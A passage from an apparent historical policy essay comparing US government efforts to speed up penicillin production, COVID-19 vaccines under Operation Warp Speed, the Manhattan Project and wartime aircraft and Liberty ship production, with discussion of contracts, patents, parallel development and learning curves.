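Penicillin supply met both military and civilian demand later than 1943, the date Sampat gives. The army was still taking 85 percent of output in 1944, civilian hospitals could buy only limited amounts from that June, and the government rationed the drug until 1945.

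### Where firms held back, and the bet on synthesis

Bush was unhappy with how little the firms had shared by 1943. He wrote that they had cooperated "after a fashion" but had not made their manufacturing processes generally available. He also thought it would hardly be fair to make companies that had paid for development give their knowledge to newcomers. Albert Elder, who coordinated the WPB's programme, later said that a free exchange of information would have brought faster progress. He may have been right that sharing existing knowledge would have helped, but firms that expected to give everything away might have put less effort into producing new knowledge.

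The companies also had reason to put their best chemists on synthesis rather than fermentation. Nobody could patent penicillin itself, because the molecule was already known, but a company could patent a way of making it from simpler chemicals. Merck expected synthetic penicillin to make fermentation plants worthless, as synthesis had already done to the extraction of vitamin B from natural sources. CMR's leaders agreed that synthesis was the surer route to mass production and enlisted nine firms, two universities and an Agriculture Department laboratory to attempt it.

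The penicillin makers shared even less. In August 1943 A. N. Richards, CMR's chairman, told Bush that Merck and Squibb were exchanging findings by formal agreement and Pfizer was doing so to some extent, but that "otherwise, there is no pooling". CMR responded with new contracts under which each firm would report to OSRD, which would pass on general findings without revealing the firm's trade secrets. OSRD could decide who received the patents on any invention that owed something to the exchange, and could require the owner to license it for a reasonable royalty. Bush would settle disputes.

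Costello doubts that the firms had much choice. The WPB could deny them priority for supplies and equipment on OSRD's advice, and OSRD offered university and British findings to firms that signed. A priority system built to manage shortages can therefore also be used to make companies accept terms on information and patents.

The attempt to synthesise penicillin failed during the war. Some scientists had promised results within months, but the chemistry was harder than they expected, the British and American groups shared too little, and the chemists could not get enough natural penicillin to work with. The cost of the attempt is hard to establish. Sampat writes that CMR put more money into synthesis than into natural penicillin. But the contracts with companies were token agreements without payment, and Costello found that the firms used their own funds although the government had offered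 to pay. The companies therefore probably bore most of the cost, which they could hope to recover through the price of the penicillin they sold to the government.

Pursuing both synthesis and fermentation had drawbacks besides the expense. CMR had to divide a scarce stock of penicillin between the two programmes. Some firms were also reportedly slow to build fermentation plants because a breakthrough in synthesis might have made the plants useless. The synthesis programme may therefore have delayed fermentation, the method that worked.

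Costello goes further and blames patents for most of the two and a half years between the December 1941 meeting and the first sales to civilian hospitals. This probably overstates their role, because over the same period scientists had to find better strains, engineers had to build large tanks while materials were short, and doctors had to show that the drug worked. The synthesis research did help chemists develop semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

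No source gives a reliable figure for how much government involvement sped up penicillin production. Merck and Pfizer were interested before the government was, so American firms would probably have made penicillin eventually. But the government laboratory in Peoria developed the production method, and the state guaranteed purchases and supplied scarce equipment. Most of the gain must have come in mass production, because Fleming had already discovered penicillin and the Oxford team had shown that it worked in patients.

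### Operation Warp Speed

On 9 February 2020 Peter Navarro, an economic adviser to President Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines that would develop several candidates at once and could move money to the best of them. Operation Warp Speed began on 15 May as a partnership between the health and defence departments, other agencies and private companies, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. The operation aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year.

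Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small health agency that Congress created in 2006 to turn research into drugs and vaccines for emergencies. BARDA could pay companies large sums in advance and had some freedom from antitrust rules when it wanted firms to cooperate. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, count $26.5 billion in BARDA contracts for COVID-19 by April 2021, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which normally dominates US medical research, had spent about $4 billion. Adjusted for inflation, BARDA's contracts came to more than three times what OSRD spent in all of the Second World War. The pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021 by one estimate, and the contracts were less than 0.2 percent of that.

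The programme supported eight vaccines and announced six of them:

- Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's own cells to make a viral protein.
- AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used another virus to carry the instructions.
- Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used the protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

Moncef Slaoui, who directed the programme, said it chose candidates that could enter trials by the end of 2020 and that factories could make quickly in large amounts. Some economists argued that it should have backed more candidates, given how many vaccines fail.

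Warp Speed paid for trials, factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production overlapped with testing. The contracts also usually let the government buy doses at a set price if a vaccine succeeded. In theory, an advance purchase commitment can be open to any company that meets the standard, so the state doesn't have to choose among companies. Warp Speed's commitments named the company, so officials did have to choose, but this approach also put the United States near the front of the line for doses.

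The government's priority ratings for vaccine contracts served the same purpose as the War Production Board's control of equipment for penicillin, and the factories that Operation Warp Speed financed added capacity.

### How much of the speed came from earlier research

On 30 April 2020 a *New York Times* editorial warned that a vaccine probably would not arrive soon, and noted that the previous record for developing one was four years. US regulators authorised the first two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Warp Speed was not responsible for all of the roughly three-year difference.

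Both of these vaccines used mRNA. Funding agencies at first declined to support mRNA research, and the breakthroughs came in the mid-2000s. Before the pandemic, NIH had also funded research that went into Moderna's technology. Studies of the related SARS and MERS viruses had identified the spike protein on their surface as a promising target. Once the new virus's genetic sequence was public, developers could design a candidate quickly, and they did so before Operation Warp Speed existed.

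Pfizer's Warp Speed contract paid for doses but not development, yet its vaccine was one of the first two. This suggests that at least one company could reach a working vaccine in 2020 without American development money, although its partner BioNTech had German government support and the promised purchase removed much of the commercial risk. Earlier science probably accounts for most of the speed up to the first human trials. Warp Speed's contribution is clearer in the large trials and in the number of doses ready when they ended. Gross and Sampat call the programme's results extremely successful but also describe it as notoriously opaque, so credit cannot be divided precisely between the programme and earlier science on this evidence.

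### What coordination added

Gross (2021) lists the same crisis methods in the penicillin and COVID-19 vaccine efforts, including parallel projects and manufacturing before success was certain. In both cases, the government also relied on agencies that were new or had been minor before the crisis. NIH's usual process, in which scientists propose projects and other scientists review them, was too slow in 2020, so NIH awarded one-year supplements to existing grants without such review.

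CMR needed penicillin makers to share more trade secrets than Warp Speed needed from vaccine makers, partly because the penicillin makers were all trying to produce the same molecule. A better strain or tank at one firm could help every other firm. The vaccine makers had different products, so one company's manufacturing method might be of little use to another. Warp Speed could therefore get much of what it wanted by paying rivals to work in parallel.

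Outside vaccines, the American response to COVID-19 lacked much of the coordination that CMR had provided. CMR spent over a fifth of its budget on the search for malaria drugs, in which it and related programmes examined more than 14,000 compounds. It divided the work so that laboratories didn't repeat each other's tests or leave large gaps. The army finally used atabrine, a drug it already had, which doctors had feared was too toxic until CMR's research found a suitable dose. In 2020 NIH tried to coordinate trials of treatments, but Gross and Sampat know of no body that looked for gaps and duplication across the whole effort. Many teams tested the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, and trials competed for a limited number of patients.

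Distribution was harder in 2020 too. Commanders could order soldiers to take atabrine, but COVID-19 vaccines had to reach the whole population through the states and a fragmented health system. International cooperation was also weaker. Britain had brought penicillin to the United States as an ally, whereas the US vaccine effort did not collaborate with the Chinese and Russian ones.

### What competition kept

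Companies in both programmes kept the skills and market positions they had gained. Pfizer was a chemical manufacturer that filed an average of 3.4 patents a year between 1930 and 1945. In the 1950s it was a leading drug company and filed almost 43 a year. Penicillin became cheap after the war, with companies competing to sell it, because nobody held a patent on the basic drug and the government's process patents were free to use. The companies then looked for newer antibiotics that they could patent, and Costello found much less price competition in those.

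Senator Kilgore's objection to OSRD's patent terms came up again with COVID-19 vaccines. Activists wanted Warp Speed's contracts to guarantee wide access. In Pfizer's case the health department replied that it had not paid to create the company's intellectual property and so had no rights to it. The companies' defenders argued that firms would not have joined without patent rights, much as OSRD's contractors had argued in 1940.

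Patents may matter less to control than this dispute implies. AstraZeneca and Moderna promised not to enforce theirs during the pandemic, but by mid-2021 Gross and Sampat had not seen many generic manufacturers enter the market. Other manufacturers may have doubted that the promises would last long enough for them to profit. They would also have needed practical knowledge of how to make the vaccines at scale, which patents do not fully describe. Bush had failed to get the penicillin companies to share similar knowledge.

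## The atomic bomb: private contractors under army command

The US government asked much more of companies for the atomic bomb than it had for penicillin. Companies built and ran factories they did not own to make a product they could not sell, and many of their workers did not know what they were making. The project began as a small research effort under OSRD, and by the summer of 1944 it employed more than 125,000 people.

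### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that this splitting, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and start a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that such a reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed Germany was supporting research on it. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but its first spending, in February 1940, was only $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy.

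More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235. By March 1940 researchers at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235. A year later Glenn Seaborg at Berkeley identified plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and by May 1941 he had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Either material might fuel a bomb, but American reviewers that spring did not expect one before 1945. British scientists on the MAUD Committee were more hopeful. In a draft report that reached Bush in July 1941, they estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October, and the president gave his approval in January 1942.

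When the army became responsible for building the plants in the summer of 1942, scientists knew which two materials to make and had several possible ways of making them. They had not yet achieved a chain reaction or produced a weighable sample of plutonium, and they did not know how much material a bomb needed. A review in November 1941 had estimated between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. In the autumn of 1942 a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer doubled the working estimate, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times the earlier estimates.

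OSRD kept the research until 1 May 1943, when its contracts passed to the army. Gross and Sampat valued those contracts at $19 million, less than 1 percent of the project's total cost.

The army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and in September put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project. On 1 December, before the science was complete, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved full-scale production on 28 December. Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened the following spring to design the weapon. The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

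An early estimate put the project's cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a final figure of $2.2 billion up to 1946. In its peak year the project took 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to fund it while knowing almost nothing about it.

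Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013) shows in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that this figure understates the effort because workers kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, averaged 20 percent a month. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

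### Factories that the state owned and companies ran

The other main production site was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the army built its uranium plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated it. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created Kellex to design the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, which Union Carbide ran. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium plants at Hanford. Nobody had made atomic materials in bulk before, but these companies knew how to turn a laboratory process into a working factory.

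DuPont had long designed and built its own plants. In the First World War it had built an explosives factory near Nashville and a town for 30,000 people. Groves wanted the company to produce plutonium, and in October 1942 he told its managers that the outcome of the war might depend on DuPont. The company hesitated because the chain reaction was far outside its experience and it was already short of engineers. After reviewing the research for a week, its experts thought that regular production in 1945 was possible on favourable assumptions, but unlikely. DuPont accepted anyway. The Nuclear Museum quotes Crawford Greenewalt, one of the company's managers, as saying that after an assurance from the president "it became a question of patriotic duty".

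The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes the resulting agreement as a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no profit from the bomb. The fee was included "for purely legal reasons", according to an extract from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. The government received all patents and in return indemnified the company against losses and liabilities. Roosevelt initialled a letter from Bush explaining why the United States was taking responsibility for the unusual hazards.

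Electronics companies had refused to work for OSRD on terms that put their patents at risk. DuPont could give its patents away because it did not intend to stay in the atomic business. It bargained instead for complete control of the plutonium work, and Groves gladly agreed because this spared him from coordinating a company with a university.

Because the state owned Hanford, another company could run it after DuPont left. DuPont asked to leave in September 1945, and neither Groves nor the secretary of war could persuade it to stay beyond October 1946. General Electric then took over. When the government asked DuPont to build new reactors in South Carolina in 1950, the company first demanded full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. The fee was again one dollar, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, and the government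 had only just paid the first dollar. The state owned the buildings and patents but depended on a few companies for people who could design such plants.

The project also had an exceptional claim on scarce materials. In its own history of its priority ratings, the Manhattan District (1947) maintains that the bomb could not have succeeded without this claim. Officials at first kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, then raised it slowly, reaching AA-1 only in July 1944. Some of that rise only matched increases in other programmes' ratings. Priority for individual orders probably mattered more. From September 1942 the district could give an urgent order an AAA rating, which put it ahead of nearly everything else, and the War Production Board issued hundreds of special instructions to keep the project's orders on schedule. When copper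 was short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make magnet coils for Y-12.

### Parallel routes to uranium and plutonium

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so the only way to separate them is to exploit the small difference in their mass. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier with millions of tiny holes. Molecules that contain the lighter isotope move slightly faster and so pass through slightly more often. The masses of the two kinds of molecule, 349 and 352 units, set a limit on how much one pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238:

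α = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

Enriching uranium from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent means multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by almost 1,300. At a gain of 0.43 percent per pass, this takes more than 1,600 passes, even with perfect barriers.

The electromagnetic method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so separate collectors can catch each isotope. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram. A centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so that the heavier isotope moves outwards. In thermal diffusion, the lighter isotope gathers near the hotter of two walls and rises. The plutonium route avoids isotope separation. In a "pile", an early reactor that uses graphite or heavy water to slow neutrons, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium,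 which chemists can extract because it is a different element.

Expert opinion on the best way to make fissile material kept changing. Many scientists at first favoured the centrifuge. The MAUD Committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed everything else. In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not decide which method was best, so they recommended pushing all the leading ones towards production at once. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking its parts, and ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic and plutonium plants. Within weeks a review committee had moved gaseous diffusion to first place. By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on the method, because nobody could make enough barrier of adequate quality.

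The costs below run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Research only | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for Y-12 |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | $478 million | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
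| Plutonium from graphite piles (Hanford) | $390 million | Plutonium for Trinity and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | A reserve that Hanford's piles did not need |

The uranium bomb was ready in time because Groves combined three enrichment methods instead of continuing to look for a single best one. The project's leaders had set thermal diffusion aside, but a navy scientist, Philip Abelson, had kept working on it. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into Y-12, the electromagnetic plant. That September Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a thermal diffusion plant running with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. In 1945 thermal diffusion did the first part of the enrichment, gaseous diffusion took it further and Y-12 finished it. If the United States had followed the MAUD report and backed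 only gaseous diffusion, it would probably not have had a uranium bomb that August.

The three uranium plants cost just over $1 billion and supplied one of the three devices exploded in 1945. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the other two for well under half as much. Plutonium alone would have produced a bomb at almost the same date, but nobody could rely on that in 1944. Plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simple "gun" design planned for uranium, which fires one piece of the metal into another. Los Alamos therefore had to turn to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that officials tested the method at Trinity because they were not certain it would work. If it had failed, the uranium plants would have saved the project a great deal of time.

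The project saved time by overlapping stages of work. Stone & Webster broke ground for Y-12 in February 1943, a month before the designers settled the plans. The project also skipped the pilot plant that would normally have come first. Groves wanted the first ring of separation tanks running by July, but it didn't start up until autumn. The tanks leaked and the magnet coils short-circuited, and he shut it down in December. The first four rings did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would have revealed some of these faults, but building and running one might well have taken longer than the delay. DuPont was more cautious and built a trial pile and a small chemical plant at Oak Ridge while it prepared Hanford.

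### How the scientists lost influence

Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein with his letter, did much to start American work on the bomb, but they had little authority over it even before the army arrived. In 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee and stopped further publication of uranium research. Gosling dates the larger change to the middle of 1942, when research scientists went from dominating the project to playing a supporting role in a construction enterprise.

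The change was most obvious at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi had built his pile. Its scientists had hoped to develop the plutonium plants themselves, and they complained that the laboratory was becoming little more than a subsidiary of DuPont. In October 1942 Groves gave them a week to settle on a pile design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. They could still influence technical decisions, but they had no comparable say over what the bomb was for. When Fermi's calculations showed that a chain reaction would be easier to sustain than expected, the laboratory proposed cooling the Hanford piles with water, and Greenewalt reluctantly chose its design over DuPont's own.

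In June 1945 seven of the Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before observers from many countries. Four senior scientists on the project, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing.

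Army control alone cannot explain why the dissenting scientists failed, since the scientists disagreed among themselves. But it meant that the dissenters' objections had to go through the organisation they were objecting to. They had also lost most of their bargaining power, because by then the project needed very little more from Chicago.

### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

Scientists had more success in Congress after the war. Many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members appointed by the president. The commission took over from the army at the end of that year.

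The act took control from the army but kept it with the state. The commission owned all fissionable material and, with minor exceptions for research, every plant that could produce it. The act also created a category of secret information called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. The definition applied wherever the information came from, so a private researcher's discovery could be secret from the start. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also blocked most exchanges with other countries, including Britain, which had sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

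Inventors could no longer patent atomic weapons or methods useful only for making fissionable material. The army had already come close to this by using patents, on the president's orders, as a means of control. According to the Manhattan District, all new contracts assigned patent rights to the government.

Private companies still ran the plants after the war, and some scientists trusted them no more than they had trusted the army. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the commission, says that a change of contractor at Oak Ridge's research laboratory did not inspire confidence, although Union Carbide had promised to emphasise basic research.

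By the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and the government wanted to encourage them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and operate reactors under licence, see restricted data if they had clearance, and patent civilian inventions. It also let the government share civilian nuclear technology with other countries under formal agreements. Weapons remained a state monopoly, and the government kept ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964. The eight years of complete monopoly before the Act may have delayed civilian nuclear power, but probably not by much, since few companies would have paid for a power reactor in the late 1940s even if the law had let them.

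### Can a state speed up any technology?

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of what a determined government can do, and some people now call for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Gross and Sampat describe the original Manhattan Project as a common but often flawed model for tackling large problems. They say the project proper began only after OSRD had established the basic science, and that its task was to produce enough material for a bomb as quickly as possible.

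In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) make a similar argument about a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. By 1942 the bomb had a large surface area because one team could work on separating isotopes while others studied metals or explosives. In 1932 it had almost none, and Levin and Maas think the United States could have spent even 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics that year and still not have had a bomb by 1935.

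One could reasonably object that fission might have been discovered sooner if more chemists had checked Fermi's results. He split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and Hahn and Strassmann didn't identify what was happening until four years later. But an official with money to spend in 1934 would have had no reason to choose that experiment over hundreds of others, so Levin and Maas's main point still holds.

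The Congressional Research Service compares the bomb with American energy research after the oil crisis of 1973. In 2008 dollars, the government spent $118 billion on energy technology over 35 years, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, with less impressive results. As with radar, the government was the bomb's customer, and it did not need the bomb to be cheap or clean. The bomb also had a single goal, whereas energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. Energy research received less money per year, about $3 billion against $4 billion for the bomb, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap in results. Because everyone agreed on what would count as success, the army could pursue several methods without knowing which would work.

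The programme's effect on speed is hard to quantify. No company would have built an atomic bomb on its own, so the useful comparison is with a slower or smaller state programme. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test came about two weeks after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, despite having spies inside the American project and knowing from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. The Soviet project used about 600,000 people, according to estimates that Wellerstein cites. Without the American programme, the first bomb would probably have come several years later, and most of the time saved was in production.

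Britain's experience supports this view. In 1941 its scientists had a clearer plan for a bomb than the Americans did, but Britain could not spare the resources for full-scale plants while fighting for survival, and it reluctantly accepted American leadership. Germany had discovered fission and by the spring of 1940 had set aside a large part of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research, but its government never settled on a coherent strategy. Political will was only part of the difference, since the United States was also richer and out of reach of enemy bombers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, before Groves took command. The Americans did not learn this until late in the war, so fear of a German bomb kept them hurrying for more than two years after the danger had largely passed.

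## Aircraft and ships: mass production in the Second World War

The United States already had working designs for bombers and cargo ships when it entered the war, so its main problem was building them in very large numbers. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity, yet in 1944 alone its factories made about twice that many. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) describes the aircraft industry as a young one that had built planes almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. Spending on aircraft peaked at 10 percent of pre-war GDP, a far larger share than spending on the atomic bomb ever reached.

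### Paying for the factories

In the summer of 1940 officials assumed that private capital could pay for the new munitions plants, according to the War Production Board's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944). But companies had just come through the Depression and feared that the plants would stand idle after the war. That October Congress let companies deduct the whole cost of an approved plant from their taxable profits over five years, instead of over the plant's normal life.

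Suppose a factory cost $1 million and would normally last 20 years. The usual deduction would be $50,000 a year, but the wartime rule allowed $200,000. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the company would save $80,000 a year in tax rather than $20,000. It would also get the whole deduction while its wartime profits and tax rate were high. The rule helped companies with small profits less, and every company still had to find the money to build its factory first.

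The state paid for plants that companies would not finance even on these terms. A law of June 1940 allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, to set up subsidiaries that could build factories and lease them to private firms or, if necessary, run them. The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), created that August, became the most important of these subsidiaries for manufacturing. It owned each factory and leased it to a private company, usually with an option to buy it after the war. The company still bore the risk of operating the plant, according to American Affairs.

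By the end of the war the DPC owned between 10 and 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. Time magazine counted 1,753 plants that it owned in whole or in part, worth $9 billion. They included a tenth of American steel capacity and an entire synthetic rubber industry, which was larger than the pre-war rubber market. State money removed the wait for a willing investor, but construction still took time. Ilzetzki found that spending on buildings in the aircraft industry led to working floor space about nine months later.

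### Contracts and materials

Most aircraft contracts were cost-plus, with a fee for each aircraft fixed in advance, so a maker earned nothing extra by cutting its costs. To prevent profiteering, the law also capped profits, at 4 percent of costs by the end of the war. Where the cap applied, cutting costs could reduce profits. For example, a maker could keep at most $10,000 on a bomber that cost $250,000, but only $8,000 if it cut the cost to $200,000. Officials also renegotiated many contracts afterwards, and most aircraft makers had lower profit margins during the war than before or after it. Profit on each aircraft is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for any efficiency gains at these plants.

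Companies also needed workers, machines and metal. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, which freed the country's largest group of mass-production factories for war work. The armed services gave out so many high priority ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed any steel. In 1943 the War Production Board therefore moved to the Controlled Materials Plan. The Board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and gave each agency, such as the army or navy, a fixed share to divide among its contractors. A company with an allotment could then plan production around metal it could expect to receive.

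### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was the most famous attempt to apply car-making methods to aircraft. Sorensen, a Ford executive, had visited Consolidated Aircraft's B-24 bomber factory in San Diego and thought its workers fitted each plane together as a tailor fits a suit. Ford proposed to divide the B-24 into standard parts, mass-produce them and join them on an assembly line. Managers in the aircraft industry doubted that this would work for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts.

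Construction of the Willow Run bomber plant, which the Defense Plant Corporation owned and Ford ran, began in the spring of 1941. By the end of 1942 the plant had completed fewer than 60 bombers, and critics were calling it "Will It Run". Car makers save labour by investing in expensive tools for a design that rarely changes, but the B-24's design kept changing as crews reported problems from combat. Each change could make some of Ford's tools useless. Across the industry, the army dealt with design changes by buying standardised aircraft and sending them to modification centres, which adapted them for particular uses. Willow Run also stood in a rural area with little housing, and at its worst it lost workers at a rate of 50 percent a month.

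Output passed 300 bombers a month around the end of 1943 and peaked at 428 in August 1944. The plant made about 8,700 B-24s in total, including some 1,900 shipped as kits for other factories to assemble. Even with an existing design, public money and experienced engineers, Ford needed about three years to get from bare ground to full production.

Willow Run may not have given the air force more bombers sooner, despite its high final output. Until well into 1943, it used machine tools and workers that Consolidated might have used to build aircraft faster by the old methods. By 1944, it was producing bombers at a rate that would have been hard to match by hand methods. The plant probably sped up bomber supply for a long war but would have slowed it for a short one.

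### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. This relationship is called the learning curve. If the first unit takes L₁ hours and each doubling cuts the labour by a fifth, unit number n takes

Lₙ = L₁ × n^(−0.322)

The exponent comes from the size of the reduction, since 2^(−0.322) = 0.8. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the later ones take:

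| Aircraft | Doublings | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 1 | 80,000 |
| 4th | 2 | 64,000 |
| 8th | 3 | 51,200 |
| 16th | 4 | 40,960 |
| 32nd | 5 | 32,768 |
| 64th | 6 | 26,214 |

The eighth aircraft takes about half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth about a quarter. Labour per aircraft falls more over the first seven aircraft after the prototype than over the next 56, because each doubling of total output takes more aircraft than the one before.

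If experience alone lowers costs, the curve seems to give governments a way to get savings years sooner, by placing large early orders. A factory that makes one aircraft a month needs more than five years to reach its sixty-fourth, while one that makes ten a month needs less than seven months.

That conclusion depends on experience causing the savings. Officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so efficient plants may have built more because they were efficient. Ilzetzki found this pattern in the aircraft data, where production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. Commenting on an early version of Ilzetzki's work in *Discussion*, Chodorow-Reich (2021) also warned that causation runs in every direction here. New machines and better methods also arrived over the same years. Estimates for a wide range of American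 war products attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and about half to a trend over time that did not depend on the volume of output.

### Liberty ships

American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design, between 1941 and 1945. The first took about eight months to build, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Because the design hardly changed, economists long used these ships as a clean example of workers and managers getting better with practice.

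Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to add data that earlier studies had left out on the yards' investment in buildings and equipment and on the quality of the ships. Yards had kept adding cranes, workshops and welding equipment while they built more ships, so counting only ships and hours of labour makes the effect of the new equipment look like the effect of experience. When Thompson included the investment, his estimate of learning changed markedly, and added capital explained a large part of the growth in output per worker.

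Learning still had an effect in Thompson's estimates, two of which imply that 1 percent more experience went with 0.21 or 0.26 percent more output per hour. At those rates, each doubling of total output cut the labour per ship by about 14 to 16 percent, compared with 20 percent on Wright's curve. A government that planned a production drive using Wright's curve would expect large orders alone to bring savings that in fact required it to pay for more equipment, such as cranes.

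Thompson also found that yards achieved some of the increase by lowering quality. Several Liberty ships developed serious cracks in their welded hulls and a few broke in two, although the type of steel and details of the design also contributed. In 1942, submarines were sinking cargo vessels faster than yards could replace them, so the navy and its allies may still have preferred a flawed ship that year to a sound one in 1943. But when a ship later needs repairs, the work offsets some of the hours saved in building it.

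Earlier researchers had concluded that the Liberty shipyards quickly lost what they had learned, partly because so many workers left. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records that accounted for changes in the mix of ships and found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero.

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made the B-17 bomber, suggests how a factory can keep its knowledge while losing its workers. Mishina examined why output per hour there rose by about 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though many of the skilled craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors and many of their replacements had only a year or two of factory experience. Boeing had abolished the central store for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the work. It had also divided the aircraft into more sections,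 so that more people could work on one at once without getting in each other's way. The gains came mainly from changes to the plant's layout and procedures, which stayed in place when a worker left.

### Why busy aircraft plants improved more

Ilzetzki used monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations that he calls production lines. Each report gave the floor space in use and the hours of labour that went into the last plane delivered that month, including subcontractors' work. From these he calculated total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together. TFP rises when a factory makes more aircraft with the same workers and floor space, but not when it only adds more of both.

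Between January 1942 and the peak of production, hours worked and floor space both grew about two and a half times, while the number of aircraft grew about three and a half times. This implies that total factor productivity rose about 35 percent. If output is measured by weight instead, the rise was about 250 percent, because the aircraft had become much larger.

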